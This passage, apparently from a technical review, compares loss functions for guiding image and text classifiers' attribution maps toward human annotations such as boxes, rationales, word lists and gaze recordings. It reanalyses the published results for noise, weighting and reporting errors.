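Guidance occasionally improved classification too. One bias-free model gained 7.2 percentage points in EPG and 1.4 in F1, and another gained 11.9 in IoU and 1.4 in F1. More often, better localisation came with a lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that an object's surroundings predict its label in both the training and test images, so a network that stops using them loses useful information.

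People also use such information. Sauter and colleagues showed participants cropped photographs of real and toy cars, then the full images. Participants changed their answers 99 times, and 80% of those changes were from wrong to right. The researchers had chosen the six pictures to illustrate this point, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people need context.

Sauter and colleagues replicated 18 of the 480 guided models, all on COCO and each trained once. The Energy loss again gave the best EPG for every network. With RRR* at the last layer, however, models either did worse than the unguided network or improved EPG only by losing F1. One reason could be how RRR* behaves when the brightest region lies outside the box. They could not check the result for IoU because the published code did not include the thresholds.

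They also found that EPG depends on box size. A uniform map scores 0.8 if the box covers 80% of the image and 0.05 if it covers 5%. In their B-cos model, box size and EPG had a correlation of 0.82. On 100 COCO images with one class each, the average EPG was 0.35, but only 0.16 of the positive attribution fell inside the object's outline. A high EPG can therefore come from large boxes or from attribution to the background inside them.

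As a remedy, Sauter and colleagues propose changing the Energy loss by dividing EPG by the square root of the box's area. On VOC, this gave a higher F1 and a lower EPG than the original loss, but weaker guidance alone could explain both changes. If the area is measured in pixels, as in their correlation analysis, the division makes the explanation loss 100 times weaker for a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and they list the same $\lambda$ for both versions.

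### Waterbirds-100

On VOC and COCO, the background is as informative in the test images as in training. It is less informative in the test images of Waterbirds-100, a dataset that places photographed birds on new backgrounds. In training, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a network can classify the bird by its background. The test set contains all four combinations of bird type and background.

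Rao and colleagues used boxes for a random 1% of the roughly 4,800 training images. They also removed the two unseen combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, from the validation set, so they could not use those images to choose when to stop training. The table shows accuracy on each combination in that order, averaged over four runs with guidance and two without.

| Network and guided layer | No guidance | Energy | L1 |
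|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 43.4% / 37.2% | 56.1% / 40.4% | 51.1% / 37.0% |
| B-cos, last layer | 43.4% / 37.2% | 53.1% / 41.0% | 49.4% / 34.3% |
| Bias-free, input | 38.6% / 39.8% | 49.2% / 47.0% | 41.8% / 40.4% |
| Bias-free, last layer | 38.6% / 39.8% | 54.2% / 42.5% | 42.8% / 45.1% |
| Ordinary, input | 53.7% / 39.6% | 47.9% / 42.4% | 51.1% / 46.1% |
| Ordinary, last layer | 53.7% / 39.6% | 60.7% / 56.1% | 55.4% / 57.1% |

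Rao and colleagues highlight the B-cos network guided at the input and report waterbirds on land as the worst group. The Energy loss raised accuracy on that group by 12.7 points, and the L1 loss raised it by 7.7. But this network was less accurate on landbirds on water, where the Energy loss added only 3.2 points and the L1 loss added none. The guided network's accuracy on these landbirds was 40%, so it still classified most of them as waterbirds, the only other class.

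The ordinary network guided at its last layer did best. The Energy loss raised its overall test accuracy from 70.8% to 78.1%, with clear gains in both unseen groups. When Rao and colleagues guided the same network at the input, accuracy fell for waterbirds on land and rose for landbirds on water. This fits their finding on VOC and COCO that the network's input-level maps are hard to optimise. The B-cos networks had the best-placed maps on VOC and COCO but gained less accuracy here, so better maps did not guarantee better accuracy.

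Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and using the area outside the box as the mask. With the Energy loss applied at the input, overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6% for the B-cos network but fell from 78.1% to 75.1% for the ordinary network.

Sauter and colleagues obtained similar results for the B-cos network in single runs on the original task. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 40.5% to 55.0% with the Energy loss and to 52.1% with L1.

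### Losses for imprecise masks

L1 and full BCE treat every cell of the mask as correct, but hand-drawn masks contain errors. Gao and colleagues note that annotators draw boundaries inaccurately and often mark only enough of the image to justify the label, and that their marks are binary while attribution maps are continuous.

Their loss, RES, uses a mask $H$ with three values: 1 where the annotator marked a region as relevant, −1 where the annotator marked it as irrelevant, and 0 where there is no mark. With $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 on marked cells and 0 elsewhere, it is

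$$L_{\text{RES}} = \max\Big(0,\ \big\lVert \big[\tanh(\gamma(\hat A - a)) - H\big]\odot \mathbb{1}\big\rVert - \tau\Big) \;+\; d\big(\hat A\odot \mathbb{1},\ h(H)\odot \mathbb{1}\big)$$

The two terms handle the three problems as follows:

- **Yes-or-no marks.** The function tanh turns the map into values near 1 above a threshold $a$ and near −1 below it, so that the first term compares like with like. Before each update, a search finds the threshold that agrees with the most marks.
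- **Inaccurate boundaries.** The tolerance $\tau$ means that the first term ignores small disagreements. In the second term, $d$ is a distance and $h$ blurs the mask, so cells near a boundary get intermediate targets. The blur is either fixed (RES-G) or learned during training (RES-L).
- **Incomplete marks.** Unmarked cells drop out of both terms, so the network may use a relevant object that the annotator did not bother to mark.

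RES ignores unmarked cells, so if nobody crosses out the red square, RES does not penalise attribution there, whereas L1 with an ordinary mask does. RES therefore suits annotators who mark what is irrelevant.

Gao and colleagues used Grad-CAM and ResNet-50 to test the loss on two tasks, classifying people in photographs as men or women and classifying scenes as natural or urban. Each task had only 100 training images. The table gives averages over five runs, with IoU measured against human marks on the test images.

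| Training | People: accuracy | People: IoU | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA (L1) | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS (BCE) | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES improved the maps much more than the accuracy. Its accuracy was about one point higher than L1's, a difference comparable to the variation between runs. With 10 or 20 training images, L1 and BCE made the classifier worse than training on labels alone, while RES still helped. The comparison changes several parts of the loss at once, so it does not show which part was responsible for the gains. The tolerance was probably not essential, because RES-L beat the unguided network at every tolerance tested, including zero.

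In the earlier GRADIA study, which used more training data, fine-tuning also improved the maps much more than accuracy. The network first learned from 3,500 photographs of men and women. The researchers then fine-tuned it with L1 on 295 validation images whose maps an annotator had corrected. IoU rose from 0.23 to 0.36, and the share of test maps that a majority of three judges found reasonable rose from 45.2% to 81.6%. Accuracy rose only from 82.1% to 82.9%, which was not a significant change.

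### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ChartGaze* (2025) compares losses for a different kind of target, recordings of where people looked on a chart. It trains TinyLLaVA-450M, a small model that answers questions about images, so that its attention maps match these recordings. Squared error with extra weight on heavily viewed areas gave the closest match. KL divergence, which treats the two maps as probability distributions, and focal loss both produced uniformly high attention along the axis and the tops of the bars. BCE combined with a Dice loss gave maps that were too concentrated and missed some important points. These are judgements of example maps, but they suggest that squared error can work well when the target is continuous and detailed.

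Liang and colleagues provide a more direct test on boxes. They trained ResNet-50 on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and applied three losses to a class activation map with the same boxes. One was an energy loss and one was the balanced BCE above. The third was soft Dice, usually defined as

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i M_i \hat A_i}{\sum_i M_i + \sum_i \hat A_i}$$

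Dice also rewards filling the mask. On the four-cell map it equals 0.351, or 0.25 without the square. The table gives averages over three runs on 5,794 test images. Box overlap is MaxBoxAccV2, a standard localisation score that measures how often a box fitted around the bright part of the map matches the annotated box.

| Loss on the map | Accuracy | Share of attribution in the box | Box overlap |
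|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.788 | 0.584 |
| Energy | 74.7% | 0.866 | 0.651 |
| Soft Dice | 74.8% | 0.786 | 0.696 |
| Balanced BCE | 73.7% | 0.837 | 0.769 |

The pattern matches Rao and colleagues' results. The energy loss did best on the share of attribution inside the box, and a loss that rewards filling the box did best on overlap. Soft Dice improved the overlap without increasing the share. Liang and colleagues found the same order on both measures when they applied the three kinds of loss to a learned gate inside the network instead of to the attribution map.

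Balanced BCE did well on both measures, which supports the view that the missing half matters. It was also the only loss that clearly reduced accuracy, by about 1.2 points. The size of the drop depends on the weight $\lambda$. When Liang and colleagues varied it, smaller values gave less overlap but kept accuracy close to that of the unguided network.

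## Loss functions that compare word scores with human rationales

For text, the explanation target is usually a human rationale, which labels each important word 1 and every other word 0. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model with six comparison functions, which they call rationale alignment criteria, and tested how well each resulting model performed on new kinds of text.

### Six criteria on a four-word example

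Let $M_i$ be the rationale's value for word $i$, $\hat A_i$ the word's score between 0 and 1, and $n$ the number of words. Five of the criteria are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac1n\sum_i(\hat A_i-M_i)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac1n\sum_i\big|\hat A_i-M_i\big|$$

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac1n\sum_i M_i\log\hat A_i \qquad\qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \frac1n\sum_i M_i\log\frac{M_i}{\hat A_i}$$

$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{M_i=1}\left(\min\left(\frac{\hat A_i}{\max_{M_j=0}\hat A_j}-1,\ 0\right)\right)^2$$

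MSE is mean squared error, MAE is mean absolute error, and KL is Kullback–Leibler divergence. The order loss is zero when every important word scores at least as high as the highest-scoring unimportant word. The sixth criterion, Huber loss, is half the squared error when the error is below a threshold $\delta$ and grows linearly above it. Joshi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1.

Suppose an annotator marks "moving" and "honest" in a film review, but not the director's name or "the". The model scores them 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order. The table gives each loss for these scores, and again after the score for the director's name drops to zero. The last four columns show how strongly each loss pushes each word's original score up or down (the derivative with its sign reversed).

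| Criterion | Loss | With the name at 0 | "moving" | "honest" | Name | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2275 | 0.165 | +0.20 | +0.35 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Absolute error | 0.425 | 0.300 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Huber | 0.114 | 0.083 | +0.10 | +0.175 | −0.125 | −0.025 |
| BCE | 0.429 | 0.429 | +0.42 | +0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 0.429 | 0.429 | +0.42 | +0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Order | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | +1.60 | −0.96 | 0 |

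Squared error pushes hardest on the word scores furthest from their targets, while absolute error pushes equally on all of them. The order loss acts only on the scores of "honest" and the director's name, and stops once the score of "honest" reaches that of the name. Like PPCE for images, BCE and KL as printed do not penalize the unmarked shortcut, which here is the director's name.

The six criteria define only four distinct objectives, because two pairs are equivalent up to a constant factor. Scores between 0 and 1 never differ from their targets by more than 1, so Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ is always half the squared error. For binary targets, BCE and KL as printed are equal, since both contribute $-\log\hat A_i$ where $M_i$ is 1 and nothing where it is 0.

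### The hinge loss

Other researchers have used losses that require less than a full match. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, argue that annotators can rarely declare a word completely irrelevant, even a word like "the", but can easily point to words that support a label. Their loss therefore penalises a marked word only if its gradient is negative:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\ -M_i\sum_j\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)$$

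Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the vector that represents word $i$. If the four scores in the example were these summed gradients, the loss would be zero, even though the director's name outranks "honest".

Ghaeini and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on two tasks. In the first, the network decided whether a sentence mentions an event, and the rationale was the word that names the event. In the second, it decided whether a sentence contains the word missing from a query, and the rationale was that word. They applied the loss to the word vectors and to two later layers. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points on the four datasets.

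The share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from about half to at least 98%, but the loss optimises this quantity. Removing the marked words is a more independent test. On one event dataset, this reduced the share of events the network found by 40.9% with the hinge loss and 32.6% without it. On the two query datasets, the differences were only 1.4 and 3 points, so the guided networks relied on the marked words a little more.

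The sign of the summed gradient is also hard to interpret, because it depends on arbitrary choices in the word vectors. Suppose a word's gradient is (3, −2), which sums to 1 and incurs no penalty. If a developer reversed the sign of the first number in every word vector, and of the network weights that multiply it, every prediction would stay the same, but the gradient would become (−3, −2) and the penalty would be 5. Input × gradient does not have this problem, because the first number and its gradient both change sign, so their product stays the same.

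### The order and gate losses

The order loss comes from *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which uses rationales produced automatically from word lists. These rationales take little effort to produce but are unreliable. In a review that begins "Painful to watch, but", a list of sentiment words marks "painful", which an expert gave an importance of only 0.1, and misses "but", which the expert rated 0.7.

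Huang and colleagues measure a word's importance by adding up the absolute values of its gradient and dividing by the total for the sentence, so each score is a share of 1. In the four-word example, the shares are 0.40, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.07. The base loss sums the squared differences between each marked word's share and $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of marked words. It equals 0.10 in the example and reaches zero only when "moving" and "honest" each have a share of one half. Every other word's share is then zero, even if the word is important and the list missed it, as with "but".

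The order loss allows such words, since they only have to rank below the marked ones. Because the loss is a ratio, converting scores to shares leaves it at 0.16.

The gate loss deals with marked words that do not matter. It switches the explanation loss on and off at random for each example:

$$L_{\text{gate}} = B\sum_{M_i=1}(\hat A_i-1)^2, \qquad B = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-\sum_{M_i=1}\hat A_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

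"Moving" and "honest" together hold 60% of the total, so training applies the loss in 40% of the steps that use this review. In those steps, the loss still favours equal shares. But training applies it less often as the marked words gain share, so a word that has already proved useful can keep a larger share than the others.

Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and ACE-2005, one of the event datasets that Ghaeini and colleagues used. They trained it five times with each loss.

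| Loss | SST: accuracy | ACE-2005: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| Hinge | 84.9% | 70.4% |
| Base | 85.1% | 70.5% |
| Gate | 85.2% | 71.4% |
| Order | 86.2% | 71.5% |
| Gate and order | 86.1% | 72.6% |

The gate had little effect on SST, where most sentences with a rationale had only one marked word, so it had nothing to distinguish. On ACE-2005, which had almost five marked words per sentence, the two losses worked better together than separately.

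They then deleted 30% of the marks in the ACE-2005 rationales at random. The base loss was now hardly better than training on labels alone, while the order loss performed almost as well as before. When they added false marks instead, the base loss did worse than the unguided network before the false marks reached 10%, while performance with the gate loss dropped only 0.6% with 15% false marks. This is good evidence for the looser losses when rationales are taken from word lists.

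### Results from ER-Test

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a pretrained transformer that can process long texts, three times with each combination of criterion and attribution method. The attribution methods were input × gradient, attention weights from the last layer, and UNIREX, a model that learns to predict word scores. In this comparison, every training example had its own human rationale.

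They trained models on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, they trained on SST sentences and tested out of distribution on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies). For natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on the e-SNLI dataset and tested on MNLI. The table gives results for input × gradient, as accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, with standard deviations over the three runs after the ± sign.

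| Criterion | SST (seen) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (seen) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 76.18 | 46.15 ± 4.38 |
| Squared error | 94.29 | 90.58 | 92.17 | 90.00 ± 5.63 | 78.98 | 54.23 ± 2.67 |
| Absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 ± 1.32 | 78.77 | 52.41 ± 4.50 |
| Huber | 94.19 | 90.43 | 92.38 | 91.83 ± 3.75 | 78.99 | 53.97 ± 3.11 |
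| BCE | 94.15 | 90.70 | 91.82 | 92.00 ± 6.98 | 79.07 | 53.68 ± 4.15 |
| KL | 94.62 | 91.63 | 93.55 | 93.00 ± 2.18 | 73.68 | 46.57 ± 1.35 |
| Order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 ± 10.15 | 79.11 | 55.26 ± 3.56 |

On SST, every guided model scored within 0.7 points of the unguided one, whatever the criterion or attribution method. The differences appeared on unseen datasets. Absolute error gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations of attribution method and unseen review dataset, and KL in the other two. On inference, no criterion was consistently best.

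The attribution method often mattered more than the criterion. With attention weights, all six criteria scored between 94.8 and 96.7 on Movies, and the scores were even closer together on Amazon and Yelp. With UNIREX, the scores on Movies ranged from 74.7 to 94.5. Joshi and colleagues suggest that UNIREX did worse because they had not trained it to be faithful.

They also tested the models on contrast sets, in which people edit test examples, usually to change the correct answer. A model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and all of its edited versions right. On film reviews from IMDb, absolute error with input × gradient raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%, the largest gain for that attribution method. With attention weights, consistency was 81.8% for BCE and 81.3% for absolute error. On the inference task, consistency ranged from 12% to 19% for the guided models, compared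 with 17% for the unguided model.

In a third kind of test, the models classified template sentences that check specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors. The order loss had the lowest failure rate with input × gradient, although it was the worst criterion on unseen reviews. BCE did best with attention weights. Absolute error's lead on sentiment therefore does not extend to every kind of new text.

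### How large the noise is

The unguided model's average on Movies comes from three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79. For example, two runs could have scored about 94 and one 82. Much of absolute error's 5.7-point advantage could then come from a single bad run of the unguided model.

Joshi and colleagues report that absolute error with input × gradient gives significant out-of-distribution gains (one-sided Welch's t-test, $p < 0.05$). If the test compared the scores of the three runs, the printed means and standard deviations give $p$ values of about 0.12 to 0.14 on Amazon, Yelp and Movies, which are not significant. The evidence is stronger for inference, where the order loss's gain on MNLI has a $p$ value of about 0.03. By the same calculation, the gains on e-SNLI are also significant for every criterion except KL. Yet they report no significant gains on the datasets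 used for training, so it is unclear how they calculated significance.

Comparing the losses within each matching pair is another way to judge the noise. Huber loss should behave like squared error with half the weight, and KL should behave exactly like BCE.

| Attribution method | Test | Squared error | Huber | BCE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | Movies | 90.00 | 91.83 | 92.00 | 93.00 |
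| Input × gradient | MNLI | 54.23 | 53.97 | 53.68 | 46.57 |
| Attention | Movies | 95.83 | 96.00 | 94.83 | 96.67 |
| Attention | MNLI | 48.60 | 50.32 | 51.28 | 49.66 |
| UNIREX | Movies | 82.50 | 88.67 | 74.67 | 91.00 |
| UNIREX | MNLI | 46.98 | 46.73 | 40.94 | 47.03 |

Small differences between criteria in these results mean little. Absolute error led the next-best criterion on Movies by 2.5 points with input × gradient, whereas BCE and KL differ by 7 points on MNLI with input × gradient and by 16 points on Movies with UNIREX. In the template tests with input × gradient, every criterion except Huber significantly reduced failures, even though squared error is the same loss as Huber at twice the strength.

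Some of the gap between BCE and KL may come from the code. The example command in Joshi and colleagues' repository sets the criterion and weight separately for important and unimportant words, using BCE for the important ones and absolute error for the rest, each with a weight of 0.5. The published formulas do not include this split. If the reported BCE models used BCE for both groups, their loss included a penalty on unimportant words that the published formula omits, so it differed from KL.

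Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, print the same one-sided BCE, but as a sum instead of an average. They describe matching the highlights as binary classification, which usually uses the full BCE formula, so their code may also penalise high scores on unimportant words.

One set of results also looks like a copying error. Joshi and colleagues list accuracy on the original inference examples in the contrast sets. For the unguided model and five of the six criteria with input × gradient, these accuracies and their standard deviations are identical to those listed for F1 on MNLI.

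### How the scores enter the loss

Raw attributions can be negative or larger than 1, so Joshi and colleagues multiply them by 100 and pass them through a sigmoid function. They multiply first because small attributions would otherwise all score close to 0.5.

A word with no influence on the output gets a score of exactly 0.5. An unmarked word needs a negative attribution to reach its target of 0, so it must count against the correct class. A loss such as absolute error therefore pushes the model to treat "the" in a good review as weak evidence that the review is bad, instead of ignoring the word. The effect may be small, since a raw attribution of −0.03 already gives a score of 0.05.

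Attention weights are never negative, so if the code treats them in the same way, no word can score below 0.5. In a 20-word sentence with equal attention, each word has a weight of 0.05 and a score of 0.993. The printed BCE would then be close to zero from the start and would hardly affect training.

The sigmoid also weakens the order loss. Suppose a marked word has a raw attribution of 0.05 and an unmarked word has 0.10. On the raw values, the order loss is 0.25. After the sigmoid, the scores are 0.9933 and 0.99995, and the loss is only about 0.00004, although the unmarked word's raw attribution is twice as large. This may help explain why the order loss did so badly on unseen reviews with input × gradient, even though it had done best in Huang and colleagues' experiment on SST. The two studies also used different networks and rationales, which may also have contributed.

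All the criteria used the same weight, $\lambda = 1$, but they were not equally strong. In the four-word example, absolute error is almost twice as large as squared error and almost four times as large as Huber loss. Joshi and colleagues also stopped training according to the sum of the task loss and the explanation loss on held-out data, so the explanation criterion affected how long each model trained. Rao and colleagues were more careful about weights in their comparison of image losses, trying three for each loss.

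### Why absolute error might do best

Joshi and colleagues argue that some words in a rationale are more important than others, so a model must be free to score them differently. In their view, a strict criterion makes the model overconfident about which words matter, and the order loss is too relaxed for the model to learn much from it. They conclude that absolute error is the best compromise for sentiment analysis.

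However, their list of criteria that penalise any deviation heavily includes absolute error itself, along with Huber, BCE and KL. They may have meant squared error, but the argument would still not fit the formulas. The gradient of squared error shrinks as a score approaches its target, so small differences between important words are penalised only lightly, whereas the gradient of absolute error stays the same size until the score reaches 0 or 1.

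The sigmoid also changes how strongly each criterion pushes up the raw attribution of an important word. The next table compares that strength for three criteria, leaving out a factor common to all three.

| Raw attribution | Score | Squared error | Absolute error | Printed BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

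Absolute error pushes least on a marked word that the model treats as evidence against the label. This could help if the annotator marked the word by mistake, since the model would not have to change much. But absolute error pushes more than ten times as hard as squared error on a word that already scores 0.95, which is the opposite of the freedom Joshi and colleagues describe.

A simpler possibility is that absolute error gave a stronger training signal at the same $\lambda$. Training with squared error at several larger weights would test this. If squared error did as well as absolute error on unseen reviews at one of those weights, the choice of formula would matter less than its weight.

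A developer without out-of-distribution data has to choose a criterion from in-distribution results. On held-out SST sentences, the order loss scored highest with attention weights. With input × gradient, absolute error scored highest at 93.93%, but Huber scored 93.89%. Differences this small are a poor guide to performance on other datasets.

### Entity recognition and hate speech

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues tested five of the criteria on two more tasks, with input × gradient as the attribution method. The first was to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They trained models on news stories and tested them on a wider mix of texts, including telephone conversations and websites.

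Absolute error again did best, but only narrowly, scoring 21.73% on the unseen texts, compared with 21.60% for squared error and 20.78% without guidance. BCE reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 64.5% on the news stories and from 20.78% to 17.3% on the unseen texts. Its standard deviation on the news stories was 13 points, so at least one run probably failed badly, though the paper does not explain why.

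The second task was to detect hate speech. Classifiers often learn to treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of hate, regardless of context. The explanation target marked these group names as unimportant and every other word as important. To measure bias, Joshi and colleagues took the absolute difference between the false positive rate for posts that mention each group and the overall false positive rate, then summed these differences across groups.

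On posts from a white supremacist forum, this measure was 1.11 without guidance, 0.56 with the order loss, and between 1.39 and 2.18 with the other criteria. The order loss also had the lowest bias on both unseen datasets. On posts from the social network Gab, it raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%.

The formulas may explain why the other losses did badly. In a 20-word post with one group name, 19 of the 20 terms in the squared error push up the scores of ordinary words, even "the". The BCE as printed has no term for the group name. With the order loss, lowering the group name's score reduces the penalty for every word that ranks below it. When a target marks words to ignore, a loss that focuses on those words makes more sense than one that treats the rest of the text as evidence.

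### A KL loss for hate speech in two languages

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, used KL divergence in a different way. They first normalise both the word scores and the rationale so that each sums to 1. In the four-word example, the word scores are the shares 0.40, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.07, the target is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the loss is

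$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.40}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.20} \approx 0.57$$

If the score for the director's name drops to zero, the shares of "moving" and "honest" rise to 0.6 and 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.16. Normalising therefore penalises scores on unmarked words, which ER-Test's printed KL does not do. However, like Huang and colleagues' base loss, the normalised loss reaches zero only when every marked word has the same share.

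Qureshi and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on two datasets. HateXplain contains about 19,300 English posts from Twitter and Gab, and BullySent contains about 6,400 Indian posts that mix Hindi and English. They applied the explanation loss only to hateful, offensive or bullying posts, and trained separate models for each of four attribution methods. The table gives each model's accuracy and F1. It also shows how much the highest-scoring words overlapped with the rationale (IoU) and how far the model's confidence fell when those words were removed.

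| Guided attribution | HateXplain: accuracy / F1 | IoU | Drop | BullySent: accuracy / F1 | IoU | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 / 0.82 | – | – | 0.84 / 0.83 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Input × gradient | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
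| Attention | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Attention gave the best classification results, although LIME matched it on HateXplain. The gains over the unguided models were at most two points, and Qureshi and colleagues do not mention repeated runs. If they held out a tenth of BullySent for testing, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure would be about 1.4 points.

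The LIME result is another reason for caution. Qureshi and colleagues do not explain how they differentiate through the simple model that LIME fits. If their code does not do so, the explanation loss cannot change the network's weights, and the "LIME-guided" model is unguided. Its two-point gain on HateXplain would then be noise, and attention's gain, which is no larger, could be noise too.

They conclude that guidance with gradients and attention makes explanations more plausible and faithful. But they don't report plausibility or faithfulness for the unguided models, so readers cannot tell whether guidance improved either. Each model's map also comes from the attribution method that guided it, so differences in overlap with human rationales may reflect the methods rather than the training.

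The best weight was $\lambda = 5$ on HateXplain and 0.05 on BullySent. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that strong guidance does harm when posts are noisy and mix languages. Since the best weight for the same loss differed a hundredfold between the two datasets, a comparison at a single weight, such as the one in ER-Test, can depend heavily on the weight chosen.

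## Where explanation targets come from and how many are needed

Most comparison functions treat the target as correct, so any error in it carries over into training. Some targets take experts hours to draw, while others take almost no effort to produce but contain more mistakes.

### Outlines and boxes

Segmentation masks are precise but slow to draw. Bounding boxes are much quicker, though they include some background. Rao and colleagues therefore used boxes, and tested how few they needed and how inaccurate they could be.

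With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 photographs, guidance raised the share of attribution inside the boxes (EPG) by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Overlap with the boxes (IoU) rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With 10% of the images annotated, the results were close to those with full annotation. These gains are in the attribution maps, but on Waterbirds-100, also with 1% of the images annotated, accuracy improved too. The B-cos network's overall accuracy rose from 68.7% without guidance to 71.2% with the Energy loss and 69.5% with L1.

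They then enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. If the largest setting applied to both width and height, it more than doubled each box's area. The Energy loss gave almost the same EPG and IoU as before, while the L1 loss, which rewards filling the box, scored markedly worse on both. An enlarged box still contains the whole object, but a box that is too small or misplaced would make the Energy loss penalise attributions on the object itself.

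### Gaze recordings

An eye-tracker can record where radiologists look while they read X-rays, so they don't have to draw anything. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most methods turn the recording into a static map, discarding the order in which the radiologist gathered and compared evidence. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) adds that some fixations come from searching, fatigue or habit, and that gaze follows the edges of a lesion only roughly.

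Radiologists also differ from one another. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays. The average correlation between two readers' gaze paths was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so a target based on one reader's gaze could differ a good deal from one based on another's.

A gaze recording covers a radiologist's whole reading of an X-ray, but an explanation loss needs a target for one abnormality. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) selects the relevant part of the recording using several cues, including when the radiologist mentioned the finding, where such findings usually occur, and directional terms. It then compares the resulting map with regions that radiologists drew by hand, which tests the target before any classifier is trained on it.

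### Highlighted words and word lists

Highlighting words takes time, partly because annotators disagree. For *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the hateful words in each of about 16,800 posts in Telugu, Hindi and English. Agreement was only 61–80% in the first rounds. After further guidance, the annotators marked the posts again, and agreement corrected for chance reached 0.81 to 0.85. This level of agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that a classifier needs exactly those words.

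A single word list for the whole task avoids this work. Joshi and colleagues merged two sentiment dictionaries into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, which covered at least one word in 93% of the SST training sentences. But the list ignores context, and their rule, as published, marks a listed word whatever the review's label. "Charming" would therefore be a target even in a negative review, and the loss would push the model to treat it as evidence that the review is negative.

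Even so, on unseen reviews the word list worked almost as well as individual rationales. Each cell gives accuracy with individual rationales, then with the list.

| Guidance | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 92.0% / 92.0% | 94.6% / 94.1% | 95.5% / 95.8% |
| Input × gradient, Huber | 90.4% / 91.1% | 92.4% / 93.9% | 91.8% / 94.0% |
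| Attention, absolute error | 92.2% / 91.7% | 94.8% / 94.7% | 96.2% / 94.3% |
| Attention, Huber | 91.9% / 91.9% | 94.6% / 94.1% | 96.0% / 95.8% |

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the list contains general knowledge about sentiment, while individual rationales are more specific to SST. The two kinds of target may also be more alike than they seem. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*) explain that the usual SST rationales come from people's sentiment scores for each phrase, which an algorithm uses to mark the smallest phrases that account for the sentence's sentiment. Joshi and colleagues cite the same source for their rationales, so these probably mark mainly emotive words, as the list does. The result may not carry over to a task such as inference, where the important words depend on the pair of sentences.

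On template sentences that test specific skills, individual rationales reduced the average failure rate in several set-ups, but the list did so only with attention and absolute error. The list often scored higher on contrast sets, but the published table repeats several averages and standard deviations exactly across different set-ups, so it may contain copying errors.

### Annotating part of the training set

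Joshi and colleagues also trained models with rationales for only 5%, 15% or 50% of the SST training sentences, using input × gradient attributions and an absolute error loss. They compared five ways of choosing the sentences. The most successful used an unguided model's attribution maps to pick sentences in which no word stood out strongly, namely those whose top-scoring words had the lowest average score.

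| Sentences with rationales | Choice | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 5% | Random | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| 5% | Lowest scores | 92.4% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
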